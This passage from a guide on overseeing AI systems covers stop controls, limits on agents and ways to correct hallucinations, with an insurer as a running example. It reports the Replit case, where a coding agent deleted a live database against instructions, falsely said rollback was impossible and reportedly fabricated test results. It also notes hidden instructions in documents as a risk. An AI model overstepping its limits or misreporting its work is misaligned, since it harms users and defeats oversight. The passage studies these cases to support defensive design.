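Rejecting an output works only if later steps use the replacement. If the payment software reads the model's score directly, a handler can reject a refusal on screen and the claimant still won't get any money.

Reversing a decision also means undoing its effects in any other system that has acted on it. A refused claim, for example, may have produced both a refusal letter and a fraud marker that another department copied. The software has to keep the old values and a list of the systems that received the decision. Otherwise, staff will reopen the file but leave the fraud marker in place.

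To pause one function, staff need to know which outputs belong to it. For the insurer to block only its assistant's answers about flood cover, the software has to sort questions by topic before the assistant answers them.

A stop switch should sit outside the system, since a fault that jams the system may also jam its control screen. An insurer can't switch off a language model that another company runs, but it can stop sending the model questions and stop showing customers its answers.

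The narrowest control that contains a fault does the least damage to the rest of the system. But when nobody knows how far the fault extends, it is safer to pause more than may be necessary and then restart the parts that pass a test.

### How damage grows

The number of wrong outputs depends on how fast the system produces them and how long people take to stop it. If a system produces *r* outputs an hour and a share *f* of them are wrong, the total is:

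*N* = *r* × *f* × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

The insurer's assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, or about 417 an hour. Suppose someone uploads a faulty set of policy documents, and 30% of the assistant's answers become false. If the insurer takes six hours to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the assistant, 750 of its 2,500 answers in that time will be false. If the insurer takes half an hour, about 60 will be false. At an average of 200 euros per error, and leaving aside any errors that reviewers catch, the extra five and a half hours cost the insurer and its customers more than 130,000 euros.

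Noticing the problem may take the longest. The hallucination detector may miss the false answers because they will match the faulty documents, so the insurer should also run its fixed test questions straight after every update. If there are 20 questions and the errors fall evenly across topics, the chance that the assistant still answers them all correctly is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

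The insurer can shorten the decision by working out beforehand how sure someone must be before pausing. Suppose it costs 10 euros to make a customer wait for an adviser. If the fault is real, each answer costs 60 euros in errors on average (30% of 200). If the alarm is false, the usual 2% error rate makes it 4 euros. With *q* as the chance that the fault is real, pausing is cheaper when:

60*q* + 4(1 − *q*) > 10

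This gives a threshold of about 11%, so the person on duty should pause the assistant even if the alarm is probably false, and investigate afterwards.

A faulty update also does far less harm if the insurer sends only 5% of questions to the new documents at first.

| Share of questions using the new documents | False answers in half an hour | False answers in six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 60 | 750 |
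| 5% | about 3 | about 38 |

A gradual release with a slow response produces fewer false answers here than a full release with a fast one. A gradual release also delays good updates, so an urgent correction may justify an immediate full release.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million because it could not stop a faulty program quickly. The program was ordinary software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The SEC, the US markets regulator, describes the failure in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

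In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new version used the same setting that had once switched the old code on. The old code used to count the shares it had bought or sold and stop when it had filled the customer's order. It no longer did so because Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 without retesting the code.

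When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares, and had sold about $3.15 billion in other shares that it did not own.

Knight had a chance to notice the problem before it did any harm. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the old code in an error message. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

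Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, so the firm spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and doing it. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits that applied, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for halting the program and no guidance for technicians on when to disconnect it from the market. Staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading.

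Staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This rollback caused the old, faulty code to run on those servers as well, which increased the rate of damage before the damage had been stopped. Disconnecting first would have given staff time to find out which version was safe.

An automatic limit could have blocked the orders much sooner. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed that limit almost at once.

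Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC also criticised Knight for responding to each earlier accident with changes to prevent that exact problem from recurring, without asking whether its controls would stop a different one.

### The stop function in EU trading rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it stop the orders from one source without stopping all of them.

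ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, said in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm with several trading systems can use a mix of switches and procedures instead of a single kill button, but one decision must be enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, immediately. This standard is useful for other systems too, because it specifies the result and leaves the design open.

The stop function covers only orders that nobody has filled yet. It could have prevented many of Knight's 4 million trades but reversed none of them. The regulation therefore adds controls that act earlier:

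- Before releasing an algorithm, the firm sets limits on the value and number of its orders, its positions, and how many instruments and venues it trades on.
- Software blocks orders that are unusually large or outside a set price range.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system disables itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event.

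The automatic cut-off is the most relevant to Knight because the damage no longer depends on how long people take to notice a fault and decide what to do. The insurer could use software that pauses a topic whenever the assistant fails three test questions in a row. Such a cut-off will sometimes stop a healthy system, so it suits functions that can be paused with little disruption.

In February 2026, ESMA issued a briefing for national supervisors on areas where their approaches to the rules had diverged, including pre-trade controls and testing (ESMA, 2026).

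### When stopping is unsafe

If a driverless car responds to a stop command by stopping dead in the fast lane of a motorway, the car behind may hit it. To stop safely, it has to keep steering and monitoring the road until it finds somewhere to pull over. The safe state depends on where the car is, so software has to work it out at the time.

Cancelling a trading firm's orders can also leave a trade half finished, such as when the firm has bought shares but not yet sold others to balance the risk. The European Commission requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions.

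The safe state for the insurer's claims model is a queue, where new claims wait for a handler and the system neither pays nor refuses them. Payments already under way should either finish or be fully reversed, so that the accounts balance. A queue is safe only for a limited time, because a family whose house is uninhabitable can't wait two weeks for a decision about a hotel. Handlers therefore have to take urgent claims first.

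If the assistant stops, customers should see a message with instructions for reaching a person and handling an emergency. A customer with a flooded kitchen who saw only an error page would not know whether to call a plumber.

The insurer must also know how much work its staff can take over. Its ten reviewers can check 650 answers a day. Even if they could write answers as fast as they check them, they would cover only 6.5% of the 10,000 questions. The plan must therefore specify which questions get a human reply the same day, and the insurer may need extra staff from its call centre. If staff can't realistically take over, managers will be reluctant to use the stop switch, which is a good reason to pause single topics where possible.

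### Who may stop the system

In the insurer's example of the faulty documents, every ten minutes spent looking for a manager adds about 21 false answers. Whoever is on duty should be able to pause the assistant without asking permission, including at night and on weekends. The insurer should also promise not to penalise anyone for a reasonable false alarm, since with a threshold of 11%, many pauses will turn out to be unnecessary.

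Restarting can have stricter rules because restarting too soon repeats the damage, whereas a delay only lengthens the queue. The insurer could require a named person to approve the restart after the assistant has passed its test questions.

Under the trading rules, compliance staff must either have direct access to the stop function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. A firm must also test its contact procedures periodically, including out-of-hours ones, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. The trader who runs an algorithm monitors it together with a risk team that doesn't report to the trader. This separation matters because a trader who is making money from an algorithm has a reason to leave it running.

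### Why stop controls need drills

People rarely use a stop switch, so its faults can stay hidden for years. The password may have expired, the switch may cover the old server but not the new one, or the only person who knows the manual process may have left. Trading firms have to test their shutdown and fallback arrangements every year. They must also check that their systems and controls can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months, because a runaway algorithm produces that kind of load.

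A drill can use a planted fault, like the test for supervisors, but it should time noticing, deciding and stopping separately. If the staff on duty take 40 minutes to notice faulty documents planted in a copy of the assistant, 15 to decide what to do and one to stop it, a faster switch could save at most a minute. The drill should continue through the manual fallback and the restart, because a team that practises only the stop may find that it can't clear the queue.

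Drills can cause accidents. In October 2011 Knight used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. One of its desks was still using that data when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The EU's trading rules require firms to run stress tests without affecting live systems. The insurer should likewise make sure that no customer can reach the copy it uses for drills.

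### Limits on AI agents

Suppose the insurer lets an AI agent settle small claims. In about 30 steps, the agent reads the file, asks the customer for missing documents, updates records, pays the claim and sends a letter.

If a person spent a minute approving each of the 30 steps in a claim, every claim would take half an hour of staff time, and a handler might as well settle it unaided. If nobody approved any steps and each had an independent 1% chance of error, about 26% of claims would contain at least one error. The insurer needs controls that let most steps run and catch those that could do serious harm.

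Permission limits determine which tools and records the agent can use. The systems that the agent connects to should enforce these limits, because the model may fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving an agent credentials only for the specific action it is about to take. An agent reading a claim would then have no working login for the payment system. The insurer could also stop the agent quickly by refusing to issue more credentials.

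Some permissions are more dangerous in combination than alone. Nannini and colleagues describe a rule that Spain's data protection authority adopted in February 2026. Under it, an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and also takes autonomous action that affects people. Otherwise, someone could hide instructions in a document, and the agent could act on them with access to private records. The insurer's agent would do all three things, since it reads customers' emails, sees their claims histories and pays out money. It would therefore need a person at some point in the process.

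That person's review is most useful before the system takes an action that nobody can undo. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards is not enough if the remaining risk is unacceptable. They propose confirmation before high-impact actions, an undo function where technically feasible, and boundaries that the deployer can adjust. The insurer could let the agent update a claim file freely but require approval before it pays a large sum or refuses a claim. It should keep such requests rare, because reviewers who approve hundreds a day are likely to stop reading them.

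Part of a task can continue while one action awaits approval. In the design Nannini and colleagues describe, the software tracks which steps depend on one another and holds only those that need the result of the pending action. While a payment awaits approval, the agent can ask the builder for an invoice, but it can't send a letter announcing the payment. Once a person has decided, the software checks the dependent steps again before running them, since the facts may have changed.

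In July 2026 Singapore's financial regulator and a group of companies published a framework in which checkpoints verify and record an AI agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. Lim (2026), in *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, reports that the case studies include insurance and that some members of the group already use the framework for payments. The article doesn't report how many bad actions the checkpoints stop.

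A spending cap limits losses from actions that look reasonable one at a time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's offices. The agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A cap on each transaction would not have prevented a long series of small losses, so an insurer whose agent pays claims should also cap the daily total. With limits of 500 euros per claim and 20,000 euros a day, the agent can wrongly pay at most 20,000 euros before someone has to look. A cap per customer would also stop anyone from splitting one large claim into many small ones.

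With staged changes, the agent works on a copy. An insurer's agent might propose corrections to 3,000 customer records, and the software would show an employee how the copy differs from the live version. The insurer could then apply 50 of the corrections, check them, and apply the rest. This works well for records and documents but not for a conversation with a customer, which has no copy to work on.

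An undo log records each change an agent makes, with the old value, the new value, the time and the permission the agent used. To reverse the agent's work, software goes through the log backwards and restores the old values. It should pause at any value that a person has edited since, because restoring the old one would erase that person's work. The agent should not be able to edit the log.

The insurer can't use a log to take back an email that someone has read, but it can hold emails for ten minutes before sending them so that staff can cancel them. The same delay would let staff cancel payments.

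### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using the agent to build an application. SaaStr reports that the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. His instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in the software enforced them. Replit's platform also used the same database for development and for live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The agent was supposed to be working on a draft, but this setup gave it permission to delete the live records.

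The agent then hallucinated, telling Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried anyway and recovered the data, as Fortune (2025) reports. He said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's statement. People dealing with an accident need information about backups that doesn't depend on the system that caused it. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent had reportedly also fabricated test results and data, so its own reports would have been a poor way to monitor it.

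Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company announced plans to separate development databases from live ones, improve its restore function, and add a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. According to Replit's current documentation, a published application gets its own live database.

Separating the databases is the strongest of these fixes because it works whatever the agent does. The planning mode helps only if the user remembers to turn it on, and SaaStr noted at the time that it still wasn't an enforceable freeze. The restore function is essential but imprecise because a rollback affects the entire development environment, including the user's own edits, according to Replit's description quoted in The Stack. Someone who discovers a bad change after a day's work may have to lose that work to undo it.

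Most of the details here come from the customer, and one accident can't show how often agents do such things. In this case, instructions alone, however emphatic, did not work as a stop control.

### Does Article 14 fit AI agents?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14's powers to monitor, override, reverse and stop a system assume a kind of control that people don't have over agents. An overseer would have to follow the agent's behaviour in real time, but agents can work faster than any person and may involve several other agents. An automatic shutdown switch works only if someone has foreseen the event that should trigger it. A rollback requires a safe state to return to, and there may be none if the agent has done something irreversible. They add that close oversight is expensive and can remove the advantage of using an agent.

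An operator can usually stop an agent by revoking its credentials, because it can't do much without them. A person can also press a stop button for a reason that nobody foresaw. It is harder to know when to stop an agent, and to reverse what it has already done. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only measures that are appropriate and proportionate, so a provider might argue that it need not make every action reversible.

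Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, accept that people can't supervise an agent step by step without defeating its purpose. Their reply is that much of the oversight can take place before the agent starts. The person responsible writes down four things:

- the purposes of the task, and which comes first if they conflict
- what the agent may and may not do
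- the values and commitments to weigh when the rules don't settle a case
- the conditions under which the agent must hand over to a person

After each period of work, that person checks the logs against these terms and revises the terms. Baum and colleagues argue that this can satisfy Article 14. Readable logs let people monitor the agent, and adjustable terms and automatic handovers let them override and stop it.

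Their example of an agent that manages a professor's correspondence shows why someone has to read the logs as a whole. The agent declines meetings, and each refusal is reasonable because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, however, most of the refusals go to students who wanted supervision, which the professor would never have chosen. Nobody approving the refusals one at a time would notice this. The insurer's agent could likewise ask for extra documents for a sensible reason each time and end up delaying mostly claims from elderly customers.

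The reply doesn't fully meet the objection, because someone still has to foresee the conditions for a handover, as they would the trigger for a shutdown. Permission limits work even when nobody has foreseen what will go wrong. An agent that can't delete records won't delete them because of a bad instruction, a software fault or something nobody has thought of. The case for oversight in advance is therefore strongest where the deployer can list the few actions an agent needs and block everything else. It is weaker for an agent with a broad job, such as managing all of someone's correspondence, where harm can come from a pattern of permitted actions.

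Baum and colleagues concede that their approach could create an illusion of control, with documents and inspection records that satisfy an auditor but don't affect what the agent does. They developed it for a single person supervising an agent, and they acknowledge that extending it to an institution would take further work. In an institution such as an insurer, the manager who writes the agent's terms may not be the person who reads its logs. The insurer could test the arrangement by giving a copy of the agent claims that should trigger a handover, such as one that requires a payment above the cap or includes an email with hidden instructions. It would then count how many reach a person before any money moves.

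## Correcting wrong answers and the models behind them

Stopping a faulty assistant prevents more false answers, but the errors will return after the restart unless someone has removed the cause. The insurer has nine remedies, which range from holding back one answer to changing the model. The times below are rough estimates.

| Remedy | What changes | Time needed | How long it lasts | Who can do it |
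|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | One answer | Seconds | That answer only | Deployer |
| Say that the answer is unknown | One answer, or part of it | Seconds | That answer only | Deployer |
| Regenerate with sources | One answer | Seconds | That answer only | Deployer |
| Revise the flagged claim | One claim | Seconds to a minute | That answer only | Deployer |
| Fix the reference document | Every answer that relies on it | Minutes to days | Until the facts change | Deployer |
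| Change the instructions | Potentially every answer | Minutes, plus testing | Until the instructions or the model change | Deployer |
| Retrain | The model's general behaviour | Days to months | Until the next model version | Provider, or a deployer with an open model or a tuning service |
| Edit a stored fact | A small part of the model | Minutes, plus testing | Later edits may undo it | Whoever holds the model's weights |
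| Unlearn a fact | The model's weights | Hours to days, plus testing | The fact may resurface | Whoever holds the model's weights |

Changing the model itself is not always the best way to correct its errors. Pesaranghader and Li prefer retrieval to retraining for outdated facts. They recommend clearer instructions for vague requests and further training for gaps left by the original training. A deployer whose model runs on another company's servers has fewer options because it can change only the settings the provider exposes.

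### Withholding an answer or part of it

Withholding an answer works whatever caused the error, since the customer never sees the answer. But it also holds back correct answers that the detector flagged by mistake, 490 a day in the insurer's case. It does less damage if the assistant admits that it doesn't know one point and answers the rest. For example, it could tell a customer that the policy covers flood damage up to £50,000 and that an adviser will confirm the reporting deadline.

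Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how this caution affects accuracy in *FinGround*. Their system answers questions about company filings and checks each claim against the documents. When it removed the claims that failed instead of replacing them, its accuracy over all questions fell from 71.2% to 63.8%, and some users presumably lost the figure they had asked for.

Removing a claim can also mislead. If the assistant misstates an exclusion for garden walls and the software deletes the sentence, the customer may conclude that the policy covers the walls.

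### Rewriting an answer

If the search returned the wrong passage, the assistant can search again and write a new answer from better sources. Asking the model again without new evidence is much less promising, because models often repeat their errors. A new answer may also get something wrong that the old one got right, which is a reason to revise only the flagged claim.

FinGround finds the words that express the failed claim, searches for evidence again if necessary, and writes a replacement that cites a paragraph or table cell. Of 300 rewritten claims, 93.2% were faithful to the sources, but 4.1% introduced a new error. If those errors are independent, an answer with three rewritten claims has about a 12% chance of containing at least one new error. The system therefore writes a new answer when three or more claims fail.

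The process is fast and cheap. Guo and colleagues report that 95% of queries finished within 3.8 seconds, at about $0.003 each, or $30 a day for 10,000 answers. But the way FinGround handles conflicting filings would be wrong for the insurer. It uses the newer filing and notes the conflict, when the older wording may be what applies to a customer's policy.

### A detect-and-correct workflow, step by step

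Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FastDC*, timed a complete workflow that finds doubtful answers and revises them. They ran it with Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, on one graphics processor (GPU):

1. The model answers the question and writes ten more answers to it at the same time.
2. Software scores the original answer for uncertainty. If the score is at or below a threshold, the user gets the answer unchanged.
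3. Otherwise, the model writes three sets of questions that would help to check the answer. Software merges the duplicates, searches a document collection for each question and ranks the passages it finds.
4. The model takes the evidence one item at a time and decides whether the answer needs revising. If it does, a second call to the model rewrites it. The next check uses the revised version.
5. After the last check, the user gets the final answer.

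Suppose the answer is that a museum opened in 1997 and is in central Rome. The first piece of evidence gives 1998, so the model changes the year. It then checks the location in the corrected sentence.

The uncertainty score is (*A* ÷ 10) × Σ *dᵢ*. *A* measures how improbable the model's wording was according to its own probabilities, and *dᵢ* is the difference in meaning between the original answer and extra answer *i*, from 0 to 2. Software can often stop before all ten extra answers are finished. If *A* is 0.5 and the first four differences add up to 2.0, the score will be at least 0.5 × 2.0 ÷ 10 = 0.10, even if the other six answers have the same meaning as the original. That is above the threshold of 0.083 for short answers, so the software can start the correction.

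FastDC also saves time by sharing computation between answers that begin with the same words, reusing unchanged text during revision, and starting the next check early. FastDC repeats that check if a revision changes the answer in the meantime.

| | One-sentence answers | Paragraphs of about 120 words |
|---|---|---|
| Share sent for correction | 14.4% | 55.5% |
| Average time, ordinary software | 11.4 s | 46.6 s |
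| Average time, FastDC | 7.5 s | 38.0 s |
| Time within which 95% finish, FastDC | 28.9 s | 72.5 s |
| GPU time per answer, ordinary software | 0.57 s | 1.67 s |
| GPU time per answer, FastDC | 0.37 s | 1.24 s |

The waiting times include queueing, with up to 32 questions in progress at once. At these rates, the insurer's 10,000 daily answers would need about one hour of GPU time as single sentences or three and a half hours as paragraphs. That is affordable, but the wait is a bigger problem because a customer in a live chat may leave long before 72 seconds have passed. The insurer could use the full workflow for emails and withhold doubtful answers in the chat.

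Li and colleagues measured speed and whether FastDC reproduced the ordinary workflow's results, but not how many errors the corrections fixed. The workflow will also miss an error that the model repeats in all ten extra answers. If the document collection contains an old leaflet with a 60-day deadline, step 4 could replace a correct deadline with a wrong one.

### Why detection has to come first

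*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of correcting every token without first detecting hallucinations. It used six methods that intervene while a model is writing. Some shift the model's activations in a direction associated with truthful text, and others change how the model chooses the next token. Applying corrections to every token spoiled between 26% and 90% of the answers that had been correct, depending on the model.

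The insurer's assistant gives 9,800 correct answers a day. Even at the low end of that range, applying the correction to every answer would spoil about 2,550 of them to fix at most 200 false ones. Human reviewers face the same trade-off. Even if a correction fixed every false answer, it would do more harm than good if it spoiled more than about 2% of the correct ones. Among flagged answers, that limit rises to almost a third.

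Nielsen and colleagues attribute the damage to pushing activations out of the range in which the model normally works. Their remedy is a gate that checks the activations before each token and intervenes only if they look abnormal:

1. A small neural network compresses the activations from the model's last layer into 128 numbers.
2. A second model, called a probabilistic circuit, calculates how typical those numbers are of truthful answers. The researchers trained both parts on 250 truthful and 250 hallucinated examples.
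3. If the numbers are typical, the language model continues as usual.
4. If they are unusual, the software takes the eight most likely next tokens and looks ahead to the activations that each would produce. It favours tokens that are probable and lead back towards typical activations.

In one example, a model recommends antibiotics for a viral infection. The gate detects an anomaly, and the corrected answer is rest and fluids.

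The main test used examples chosen so that half of the original answers were right. On a set of trivia questions, correcting every answer left an average of 43% right across the six methods, which is worse than making no corrections. With the gate, the average rose to 69%.

The gate protected about 78% of correct answers on average, so roughly one in five remained at risk. It also intervened in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, which may be tolerable when half the answers are wrong but not when 2% are. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. The method also needs access to the model's activations, so the insurer probably couldn't use it with an assistant bought from a vendor. The case for detecting errors first rests on correct answers heavily outnumbering false ones, so it doesn't depend on this gate.

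### Fixing documents and instructions

If a false answer came from an outdated leaflet, correcting the leaflet is usually the best remedy. The edit may take minutes, but finding someone to confirm the right wording may take days. Staff should then ask the original question again, because the search may still return an old copy or the model may not use the new text.

When the documents are right but the assistant uses them badly, it is better to change the instructions. Pesaranghader and Li suggest combining several explicit constraints, such as using only data from the source and not speculating. The insurer could instruct its assistant to give a deadline only if a retrieved passage contains one, and otherwise to refer the customer to an adviser.

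A new instruction takes effect immediately and needs no retraining, but it also applies to questions that the assistant already answered well. For example, a strict rule about deadlines might make the assistant refuse to say when a policy expires. A model can also fail to follow an instruction, as the Replit case showed.

### Retraining

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired behaviour. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that extracts the effective date from a loan agreement. Before fine-tuning, it gives a false date, 1 January 2024. Afterwards, it gives the date in the document, 15 March 2024, or "Not Stated" if there is none. They describe fine-tuning as expensive but more permanent than corrections made while the model is answering.

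Further training suits a recurring error, such as filling in missing dates, because the same training can help with thousands of documents. It is a poor way to correct a single deadline, which may change again next year. If the provider replaces the model, the deployer may have to repeat the training and testing.

### Editing a fact inside a model

Model editing aims to change a single stored fact without retraining. Its founding methods, ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), locate the part of the model that seems to determine the fact and then alter only that part.

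In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) illustrate the procedure with a question about the French actress Danielle Darrieux. A model correctly gives her mother tongue as French, and the researchers try to change this answer to English. They chose a false answer because it makes it easy to see whether the edit worked.

1. They find the token that most affects the answer, usually the last one in the subject's name ("Darrieux"), and the layer where changing its activations has the most effect.
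2. They search for activations, *m*, that would make the model answer "English".
3. They adjust that layer's table of weights, *W*, so that it turns the activations it receives for the name, *k*, into *m*.

The adjustment, Δ, is the one that minimises:

Σ ‖(*W* + Δ)*k* − *m*‖ over the new facts + λ × Σ ‖(*W* + Δ)*k* − *m*‖ over facts to keep

The first sum is small when the edit works, and the second is small when the model's other answers stay the same. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

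This procedure can succeed without the model understanding the new fact, because the model can link the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" and largely ignore the words in between. To test for this, Liu and colleagues edited models with nine methods and then gave them the opposite prompt, "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". With Llama 3 8B, the edited models still wrongly produced the new answer 52% to 89% of the time on three of the four datasets, but only 4% to 8% of the time on the fourth.

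The models also did badly when asked whether the new fact was true or false. After edits with MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B completed 93% of the sentences in one dataset with the new answer but judged only 37% of the same statements correctly. If an insurer edited a 30-day flood deadline into a model, the model could therefore answer "30 days" to the original question and still agree with a customer who suggests 60.

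### Why edits passed earlier tests

Researchers usually judge an edit by three measures, which *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) defines. Success means the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. Generality means it also gives that answer to rephrasings of the prompt. Locality means its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same.

Older evaluations of model editing reported success rates of about 96%. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six editing methods on questions that the models had got wrong before editing, and let the edited models answer normally. The average success rate was 38.5% with Llama 2 7B. For rephrased questions, the average across three models was 35%.

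The older tests had helped the models in two ways. As a model wrote its answer, the test software fed it the correct preceding tokens, so an early mistake couldn't lead to others. It also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. In one example, the correct answer is "April 1st", and the edited model writes "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The old test would have kept only the first two words and marked the answer correct.

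### How repeated edits damage a model

An insurer that routinely corrected errors by editing the model would soon need many edits, and new edits can disturb old ones because they alter overlapping parts of the model. Yang and colleagues made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch worked well at first, but its success rate fell sharply as they added the others. After 1,000 edits made one at a time, the average success rate across methods was about 10%, although a simple form of fine-tuning still had a 40% success rate.

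Newer evaluations also find that edits interfere with one another. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp drop in accuracy after only 50 edits to models that handle images and text. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) finds that older methods deteriorate significantly over 4,000 edits and proposes a more stable one.

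Edits can also damage abilities that the three usual measures don't cover. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of the combinations, the score on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell to between 21% and 28%, about what guessing would give. The measured success rate of the edits was still 100%.

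Another of the edited models kept the same general score but became worse at using documents. When Anand asked it about facts that nobody had edited and supplied a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question, its accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. The models were small, and the test was deliberately harsh because every question came with conflicting documents. But the risk is serious for an assistant that depends on policy documents, because a thousand edits meant to correct facts could make it more likely to rely on the wrong document.

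Correcting documents avoids this damage, so the insurer has little reason to edit its model even if it has access to the weights. Editing would make more sense for a model that must work without documents, and then only for a few facts, with thorough tests after each edit.

### Making a model forget

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model without replacing it. This may be useful for private or dangerous information, but it does not fully correct a wrong deadline, since the model also needs the right one. One simple method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted answers less likely. Other methods train the model to refuse.

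Forgetting a fact is difficult to verify because a question can approach it from many directions. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tried to make a small Llama model forget 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They tested each fact with three types of question:

- Direct: how many seconds after liftoff did Challenger break apart?
- Reversed: which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?
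- Indirect: how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?

After one method, the model seemed to know only 16% of the facts when asked direct questions. When other types of questions were included, 96% of the facts came out in response to at least one question. With another method, the share rose from 4% to 100%.

The models also lost knowledge that they should have kept. When asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear twice, several gave a wrong answer or gibberish, although the question has nothing to do with the disaster. Some methods replaced forgotten facts with falsehoods, including damaging ones about real people.

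Better training data helped most of the methods. When Peleg and colleagues included reversed questions and examples of nearby facts to keep, their own method removed the 25 target facts well enough that their questions could not recover any of them. Average accuracy on the facts to keep barely changed, from 51.1% to 50.5%. These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew exactly which facts to remove and had carefully prepared data on nearby facts.

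*ShadowBench* (2026) found the same gap between direct and indirect questions in a larger model. After three kinds of unlearning, Qwen3 8B still answered 58% to 69% of the indirect questions. Llama 3 8B answered only 35% to 40%, but its accuracy on control questions had fallen from 100% to between 37% and 52%, so much of the apparent forgetting was general damage to the model. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) warns that a model that passes such a benchmark may still reveal the information in some other way.

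### Keeping corrected failures as tests

Any fix to a document, an instruction or a model can bring back an old error or cause a new one. Regression testing guards against this by making each corrected failure a permanent test case. The insurer would save the customer's question, the policy version that applied, the correct answer and the passage that supports it. It would add this case to the fixed set of test questions it already runs after updates and monitoring alarms.

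Pesaranghader and Li recommend that, after a fix, the answer be rechecked with the same method that detected the error and sent to a person if the problem persists. Comparing the answer with a saved correct one is a stronger check, because it can also expose errors that the detector misses.

Repeating only the original question is not enough, as the experiments on editing and unlearning showed. The insurer can borrow their question types and write several tests for each failure. If the assistant once gave 60 days as the deadline for reporting a flood, the tests might be:

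| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | How long do I have to report a flood? | 30 days |
| Reversed | What kind of damage must I report within 30 days? | Flood damage |
| Indirect | My kitchen flooded on 1 May. Is 5 June too late to report it? | Yes, because 35 days have passed |
| True or false | Is it true that I have 60 days to report a flood? | No, 30 days |
| Neighbouring fact | How long do I have to report a theft? | The theft deadline, unchanged |

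The tests should compare facts, not exact wording. When Li and colleagues ran the same ordinary workflow repeatedly, only 22.5% to 26.9% of the long answers matched the first run word for word. A test that required identical text would fail most of the time even when nothing was wrong. For the flood question, software could check that the answer contains "30 days" and have a second model judge whether the rest agrees with the policy.

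Because of the same variation, a single pass is weak evidence that the old error is gone. If the error returns in 10% of answers, one run has a 10% chance of exposing it, while 20 runs have an 88% chance. However, running every test 20 times soon becomes expensive. If the insurer saved ten failures a day with five questions each, a full round after one year would take 365,000 answers, more than the assistant gives customers in a month. The insurer should therefore keep one set of questions for each cause rather than for each complaint, and reserve repeated runs for errors that could cost a customer a lot of money.

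Staff who write instructions or prepare training examples shouldn't see all of the test questions. Otherwise, they may correct the error only for the wordings in the tests and leave it in place for customers who phrase the question differently. Peleg and colleagues avoided this by using different wordings for training and testing.

Each test also needs an owner and a link to the policy clause it is based on. If the insurer extends the flood deadline to 45 days, a test that still uses the 30-day deadline will block a correct update. Staff should then change the expected answer for new policies and keep the old test for customers whose policies still have the 30-day deadline.

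## False statements about identifiable people

A false statement about a person can harm someone who has never used the system and may not know the statement exists. Christakis (2024), in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR*, mentions people whom chatbots have falsely described as criminals, sexual harassers or dead. In Europe, such people can turn to the GDPR, but its drafters had stored records in mind, and it is still unsettled how the law applies to a system that makes up biographies.

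### Accuracy and rectification

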